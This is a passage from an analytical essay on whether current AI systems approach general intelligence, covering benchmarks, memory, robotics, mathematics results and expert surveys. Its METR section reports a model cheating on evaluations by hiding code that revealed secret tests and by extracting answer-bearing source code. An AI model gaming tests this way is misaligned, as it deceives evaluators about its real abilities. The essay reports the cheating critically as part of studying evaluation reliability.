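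ARC Prize doesn't call this general intelligence, and said at launch that a perfect score would not prove it. Unlike most situations people face, the games have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite way to win. The move count also covers only learning during a game. Chollet's definition requires counting preparation as well, and a company could train a model on thousands of imitation games, as the Foundation suspects happened with the grids. The hidden games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

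In March, before the scores rose, the Foundation gave another reason for caution. It argued that models reason well only where they have plenty of knowledge and a way to check answers automatically, while human reasoning is not tied to a subject in this way. The claim about human reasoning is doubtful. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards they would have to turn over to check a rule. About three-quarters got it right when the rule was about the legal drinking age, and none did when the same logical problem was about letters and numbers.

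### Ten abilities, and one score of zero

A person who is good at puzzles can usually also remember what happened yesterday. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper led by Dan Hendrycks and coauthored by both Marcus and Bengio, checks whether the same is true of models. It adapts psychologists' tests to measure ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
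| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storing new memories was the weakest ability. The tests include recalling the plot of a novel read the day before and following a formatting rule learned earlier in the week. GPT-5 also lost points for making things up and for poor reasoning about pictures. It scored zero on working out an unstated rule when told only "right" or "wrong", which is close to what players of ARC-AGI-3 have to do. The table is probably out of date on at least that item.

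Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to adding up the points because a high score in one ability can then hide a complete failure in another. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on a second, the ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, is 30%, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, is 18%. Fourati's measure averages over a range of such means. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

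His objection is sound, but the new figure is no less arbitrary than the old one. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one percent would have given about 39%.

Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about the problem and recommended reporting all ten scores alongside the total. Their weights count speed, including how fast a system can move a mouse pointer, as much as all of mathematics, but they admitted that other weights would be reasonable.

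Another criticism, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is that the list covers many areas but doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. The ten abilities also come from statistical studies of people, and people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others. A person who scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories would be very unusual. There is no obvious reason for the two scores to be correlated in machines, so a few sample questions per ability may be weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

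### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a high estimate for most families, has heard about 95 million words by the age of 13 (20,000 × 365 × 13). DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 11,000 times as many as the child has heard. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 120,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

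The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may train their networks on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. The tests include pairs such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is", where the network should assign a higher probability to the first.

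In the first year, a modified transformer from the University of Oslo won, and on the organizers' combination of tests it outscored models trained on trillions of words. Most attempts to imitate childhood by presenting easy texts first didn't help. In the second year, nobody beat the organizers' baseline systems in the category that added pictures to the text.

These results show that networks can learn English grammar without trillions of words, which weakens one of the standard complaints about language models. But the tests mostly cover grammar and understanding short texts, and none of these small networks could do what GPT-5 does. The Oslo network also went through its text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In the second year, scores rose with the amount of computation, so entrants were partly replacing data with computing power. The organizers later limited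 training to ten passes through the text.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network only on recordings of one child's experience. A camera on his head had captured 61 hours of what he saw and heard between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word, the network picked the matching picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It learned words such as "ball" and "crib" without built-in knowledge of objects or grammar, though a two-year-old can do much more with them.

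Defenders of neural networks object that the comparison is unfair because a new network starts with random weights, while a baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. On this view, training on trillions of tokens replaces both evolution and childhood learning.

This objection has some merit, but evolution can't have supplied much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. It can't contain any English either. It can pass on a rough wiring plan, some reflexes and preferences, and a very good way of learning, which in a neural network would correspond to the design and the training method. Evolution therefore helps explain why present networks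 need more data than people do, but it also suggests that much better training methods are possible.

How to interpret the puzzle results also depends on how we count a model's training. If training is like evolution, Astra was new to each game and learned it in fewer moves than most people. If it is like experience, Astra had already read more than any person could in thousands of lifetimes, and may have played many similar games. The sceptics are clearly right that networks need far more data than children to learn a language, but it is much less clear that a trained network needs more data than a person to learn something new.

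### Why networks forget

What Astra learns in one game doesn't change its weights. Developers could let the weights keep changing, but they mostly don't, partly because of a problem that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989.

McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 4, until it got them all right. When they then trained it on the sums that include a 2, it almost immediately began to get the first set wrong, including 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but in a 1959 experiment they still remembered about half of it. Researchers call the networks' version catastrophic forgetting.

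A neural network can forget old answers when it learns new ones because the same weights store both. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights at 1. It is then trained to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The second weight has no effect on this case, so training raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The network now gets the new case right, but its answer to the old one is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

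Weights of 3 and −1 would get both cases right. Training on the new case alone will never find them, because nothing in the new data shows that the old answer is now wrong. Training that keeps mixing in the old case finds them easily. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain does something similar, with one region storing recent events quickly and replaying them to the rest of the cortex over a long time.

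Mixing in old examples works well but means storing them and training on them again. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind instead estimated how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and made the important ones harder to change. With this method a single network learned several Atari games one after another, though not as well as a separate network for each game did. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger networks forget less, provided they have first had broad training.

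### Notes, long inputs and new ways of training

Most present systems work around the problem without changing their weights. A model can write notes to a file and read them later, search old conversations, or work with a very long input. An input of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, as many as the child above hears in five or six weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become expensive and unreliable when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Notes also preserve only what the model selected, and a model can keep excellent notes without getting any better at the work.

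But people also rely on diaries and search engines to some extent, and they can remain intelligent without forming new memories. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. He did need other people to look after him for the rest of his life, so a zero for storing memories is hard to reconcile with independence.

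Researchers have recently made progress on changing the weights as well. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on what it had known before. Ordinary training cut its score on the old questions by 89%. Training only a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Lin's group then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few that it used much more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

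Two other results suggest that how a model learns something matters as much as where it is stored. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on correct answers, when both bring the model to the same level on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, so its weights tend to change less. In January 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues used this to teach one model several skills in a row, and it kept the earlier ones. They showed the model a worked example, then trained it to answer the same way without the example.

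Forgetting therefore no longer seems unavoidable in networks. But these experiments involved only a handful of skills or batches of facts, whereas people learn on the job for decades. The fifth doubt is strongest on continued learning. Networks can learn within a session, sometimes faster than people, but nobody has yet shown one that keeps learning from its own experience for years.

### The physical world

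LeCun argues instead that language models fall short because text contains too little information about the world. In March 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that each of her two million optic nerve fibres carries about 10 bytes a second, which gives a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes. He compared this with the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large language model at the time, one-fiftieth as much.

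The factor of fifty depends on LeCun's assumptions. In later talks he used one byte a second per fibre and a larger collection of text, which gave the child and the model about the same amount of data. Counting bytes also ignores how repetitive vision is, since most of what a baby sees at one moment was there a moment before. LeCun replies that a learner needs this repetition, because it can't learn from data in which nothing is predictable. Blind children are a bigger problem for his argument, because they receive none of this visual data yet grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, though they do learn about space through touch and movement.

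His argument from robots is more convincing. He points out that language models pass the bar exam, but no robot can do the housework that a ten-year-old can do without special training. He also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Companies run driverless taxis, but only after millions of miles of practice.

LeCun's remedy is another neural network, a "world model" that learns from video to predict what will happen next while ignoring details such as the movement of every leaf. In V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta published in June 2025, one network turns a video into lists of numbers that summarize it. Part of the video is hidden, and a second network predicts the summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels. The group first trained the system on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms so that it could also predict the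 effect of a movement.

To use the system, they gave a robot a picture of the goal. The system predicted the results of many possible sequences of movements, had the robot make the first move of the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal, and then planned again. The robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were new to it, with success rates of 65% to 80%. Planning each move took about 16 seconds. So LeCun's doubts about reaching general intelligence apply to language models, not to neural networks in general.

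The main alternative starts with a model already trained on text and images and teaches it to output movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that one such model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had also been trained in the test homes. This is evidence that a robot need not learn every room separately, although π0.5 often made mistakes. In a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household chores, the winning system earned only about 26% of the available marks, even with partial credit for unfinished chores.

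Robots do better when the job stays the same. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is still one failure in every 25 attempts, and sorting known parts is much easier than clearing up an unfamiliar kitchen.

Whether a lack of physical skills counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills out of theirs, and a paralysed physicist is no less intelligent for being unable to load a dishwasher. LeCun would answer that the physicist can still tell at a glance which plate will fall. GPT-5 scored zero on the tests of visual reasoning, which require no physical skills and include imagining how a shape looks after it has been turned or folded.

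## What current systems do in research and paid work

Few jobs consist of solving puzzles, so researchers have started giving AI systems work that takes professionals hours or weeks, such as repairing software, proving theorems and writing scientific papers. Success at this work is closer to what most people mean by competence, but it is harder to test cleanly, and the company that sells a system has often done the testing.

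### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and times them. It then runs each model about six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as

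p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and k equal to 1, a model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Someone who needed an 80% success rate could trust it only with tasks of up to 15 minutes.

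| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even after this correction, the horizon doubled about eight times in roughly three years, or once every four or five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found that it doubled about every seven months since 2019.

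The figures are less precise than they look. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older tasks. An average also doesn't show how uneven a model's performance is on tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work. It times people who are new to the project, so someone who knew the code might finish a two-hour task much faster. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program marks them. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. The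 trends were similar, but the horizons differed greatly.

In June 2026 the method broke down. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its usual set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
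|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The values differ so much because only a few long tasks determine the result. Suppose a model solves two of ten such tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Leaving out the six cheating attempts gives 50%, based on only four tasks.

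METR trusts none of the three values. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success includes work Sol didn't do, and gives a horizon far beyond 16 hours, the point at which METR considers its tasks unreliable. Based on other evidence, METR thought Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI provided some of that evidence and also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

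### Mathematics

Current systems have produced their most impressive results in mathematics, partly because a program can check them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of new problems with definite answers. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions in the first three tiers in April 2025, so Epoch commissioned a fourth tier that would challenge professional mathematicians.

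The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because in between Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, but the corrections can't explain a rise of that size.

The Tier 4 problems all had known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main online list of Erdős problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open. Each had to be hard and interesting enough that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

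So one model solved nearly everything in one set and almost nothing in the other within a few weeks. Some of the gap is due to selection, since everyone who had tried the Erdős problems, including earlier AI systems, had failed to solve them. But a high score on hard problems with known answers was evidently a poor guide to performance on open ones. Solutions to the open problems then began to appear quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

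That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of these problems and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of them.

Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If the proof passes, the reader doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, if someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes accidentally wrote "some even number", the computer would accept 4 = 2 + 2 as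 a proof.

According to OpenAI's repository, 42% of the main results passed this check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. By either count, most had no formal proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the statements in the formal proofs matched the problems.

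OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Human mathematicians make mistakes too. The company Axiom Math says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while translating one famous proof into Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

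Outsiders have looked more closely at two of OpenAI's biggest claims. One is a proof, published in September, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean version of the proof does not match the written one. In one place, the written proof needs a stronger estimate than the one Lean checked, so the check doesn't guarantee the written argument. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). People also dispute which problem the proof solves. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole.

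The other claim is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. On 10 November, five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the formal statement matches this problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that they published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to fully understand. The check is much stronger evidence than a company's word, although it was odd for a proof to become trustworthy before anyone could follow it.

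These results would probably belong in the third tier of Chen and colleagues' evidence, revolutionary discoveries. They also count against the old suspicion that networks can only repeat their training data, since nobody had written these proofs down. It is unclear how much the model did by itself. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company published the prompts for only ten papers, and that Sutherland told Scientific American such claims should count as unverified until others can repeat them.

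There is some reason for caution about OpenAI's mathematical claims. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. When OpenAI announced ten new results in August 2026, it said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company didn't say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. A mathematician told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had already made important progress on one of the ten. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention that progress.

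First Proof, a contest run by mathematicians, sets its rules in advance. In a pilot round in February 2026, entrants had a week to solve ten problems from working mathematicians, and companies' internal systems did far better than their public ones. The organizers then tightened the rules, and only OpenAI and three university groups entered the next round. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) called the models useful but deeply flawed. The contest is better evidence than successes selected by a company, but it predates the model behind the October results.

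### Research that no program can mark

AI research tests a different skill, because a computer can check whether an experiment ran but not whether it was worth running. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. An agent here is a model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results. Each agent got graphics processors for experiments, $3,000 to spend on the model, and six days, including an extension. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would for a leading conference.

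The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their own collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

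The human reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as the first results were disappointing. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A separate copy of the model criticized the drafts, often for the same faults the reviewers found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with over half the budget for the model unspent. Many doctoral students make some of the same mistakes, but few would stop with that much money left and a paper they knew was bad.

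Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work and had a stake in their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults, but they haven't reported results for newer models such as Astra. Until someone does, the study is good evidence about the systems of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about what networks will lack in a year.

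### Software and paid work

Software developers have used AI longer and more heavily than almost anyone else. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026. But more code isn't always better. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

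That gap is about what one would expect if most of the work in releasing software isn't writing code. If writing code takes a little over a third of the time a release needs, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, developers can release about 30% more. They still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. The missing downloads may just mean that people have limited use for new software.

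People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown may well have disappeared now that the tools of early 2025 are out of date, and METR later had trouble repeating the experiment because many programmers didn't want to work without AI. The result is still a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

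For GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI collected tasks from people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied in 83% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2 three months earlier.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, building designs and small games. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a good deal since, so this figure describes only the agents of late 2025.

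The difference in dates explains some of the contrast, but probably not most of it. GDPval tasks usually require one document, and the instructions include everything the worker needs. Half of the freelance projects had taken a person over 11 hours, and many required several kinds of file that had to fit together. An animation in which a character's face changes halfway through is useless to a client, even if each shot looks fine. Both tests cover a much wider range of work than METR's, but neither includes dealing with clients who change their minds.

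A 6% success rate on open mathematical problems is impressive, and the failures do little harm because mathematicians can discard failed proofs, using a computer to check the formal ones. The same rate would be unacceptable in bookkeeping, where an employer would have to redo the accounts to find the mistakes. Small errors also add up over a long job, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. General intelligence in the broad sense requires competence at most tasks, so reliability on ordinary tasks is better evidence of it than the best results are.

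### Are these systems still neural networks?

Most of the systems in these tests can do more than write text. In Epoch's Erdős test, the model can run Python, an algebra program and Lean, search 476,000 mathematics papers, keep a to-do list and hand parts of the problem to copies of itself. People wrote nearly all of these tools, and they work by applying explicit rules to symbols.

Marcus argued in July 2025 that this vindicates the hybrid designs he had recommended for decades. One of his examples was xAI's model Grok 4, which answered about 25% of the questions on a hard general exam by itself and about 39% with tools. If bigger networks alone had been enough, he reasoned, companies wouldn't have needed to add a code interpreter. Some mathematical systems fit his description closely. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues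 paired language models with Lean because the models are unreliable by themselves. AlphaZero's tree search is an older example of a hand-designed part that a network depended on.

The usual reply is that the network learned to use the tools. Nobody writes rules telling the model when to calculate, what program to write or what to do if the program crashes. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet still does the accounts herself, and we don't call her a hybrid of a brain and a spreadsheet. Some results also need few tools. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* attributes OpenAI's mathematical result of May 2026 to chain-of-thought reasoning, without the more intricate machinery that earlier systems had used.

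Both sides are partly right. The whole system is a hybrid, and Marcus was right that exact calculation is better left to a program. But the symbolic AI of the 1980s needed people to write down the knowledge and the rules for using it. Here the network supplies both, and the interpreter is the same one that human programmers use. Marcus could still answer that a symbolic checker may have helped train the network. If developers train a model by rewarding proofs that pass in Lean, some of its skill comes from Lean, even when the model later works without Lean.

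An experiment could separate these claims. Researchers would give one network the same new problems in four conditions:

1. It has no tools, but as much room to write as it wants.
2. It has ordinary tools and their manuals, and decides for itself when to use them.
3. It has the same tools, and a program written by experts decides when to use them and what to do with the results.
4. It has tools that someone invented after its training, with unfamiliar commands and a manual.

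A large gain from the first condition to the second would show that networks need symbolic tools, the modest version of Marcus's claim. A large gain from the second to the third would support the stronger version, that people have to design the combination. If the third condition added little and the network did about as well with the invented tools as with the familiar ones, the network's defenders would be right that the skill of using tools is in the network. To test Marcus's point about training, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a second network that had never practised with a symbolic checker. Only a company with a very large budget could afford to train one.

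## Expert opinion and the record of past predictions

Tests of current AI systems can't show what the next ones will do, so people also survey experts about what to expect. The experts' answers are only as reliable as their record of predicting AI, which is mixed. The surveys also asked different questions, though headline writers often treat them as the same.

### What the surveys asked

The most quoted result comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered every current approach, not just language models. Respondents could answer "unlikely" without ruling out neural networks in general, so the answer would fit both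 LeCun, who wants a different kind of network, and someone who thinks no network could ever be generally intelligent.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them from universities, and let them choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose robots and other systems with bodies. The 76% figure therefore probably covers only the respondents who chose to answer that question.

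Another result fits Marcus's views better. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic methods. But the 50% is hard to interpret, because a network that writes and runs a program might count as mostly symbolic or hardly symbolic at all.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 using answers from December 2024. For that round, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. In the first survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would reach this level by 2061. The date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the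 latest round.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that getting such a date means fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps require judgment. In 2023, the group averaged the curves (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). If three researchers put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so a single date can hide wide disagreement.

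The wording of the question matters even more. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers who gave these dates probably hadn't thought this through.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a stricter question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was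 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, was 2047. Together, the experts' two medians imply a chance of only about 40% by 2050.

Strictly, this question is about what other panellists will say. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier result in *Introducing LEAP* after confusing a forecast of the panel's opinions with a forecast of events.

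A smaller survey asked more directly about methods. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of these, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough. But 23 people (22.3%) said AGI already exists and only 20 said current methods are enough, so at least three said the first without the second, which is hard to reconcile.

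None of the surveys reported much support for the view that general intelligence is impossible for machines. In the Cybernews survey, 3.9% held it.

### Who answers, and when

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than the researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but their salaries and reputations depend on AI progress. The AI Impacts survey probably reached too few of them, because their companies publish less than they used to.

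Even with a perfect sample, a survey's forecasts go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest task, as measured by METR, that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours, already close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

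AI Digest's survey *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) opened in November 2024 and had 421 respondents. While it was running, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) points out that this score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch later measured only about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, so those forecasts may have been less wrong than they first seemed.

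People who forecast AI for a living also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. By August their dates were slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists their November update, whose title includes the claim that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "Will Happen in 2027 After All". It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a date was never very certain if a few months of news can move it by years.

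Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, before nearly all of the systems in the last two sections appeared. Their answers are good evidence of what they thought then and of how fast opinion had been moving, but not of what they would say in late 2026.

### Predictions with a date

A dated prediction is more useful than a general opinion because others can check it. *2025 in AI predictions* scores many of them and finds that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. It attributes this partly to a selection effect, since people who expect little to happen next year seldom make memorable predictions.

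| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | US Navy, in the New York Times: a perceptron that reads and writes in about a year | Wrong |
| 1995 | Vapnik: nobody sensible will use that year's kind of neural network in 2005 | Wrong |
| 2016 | Hinton: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so stop training them | Wrong about training |
| 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one of a list of AI milestones by the end of 2025 | One of them expected to lose |
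| 2024 | Musk: AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Amodei: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong |
| 2025 | Marcus: no system will do more than four of ten set tasks by the end of the year | Right |

The 1958 article also said that later perceptrons would be conscious of their own existence.

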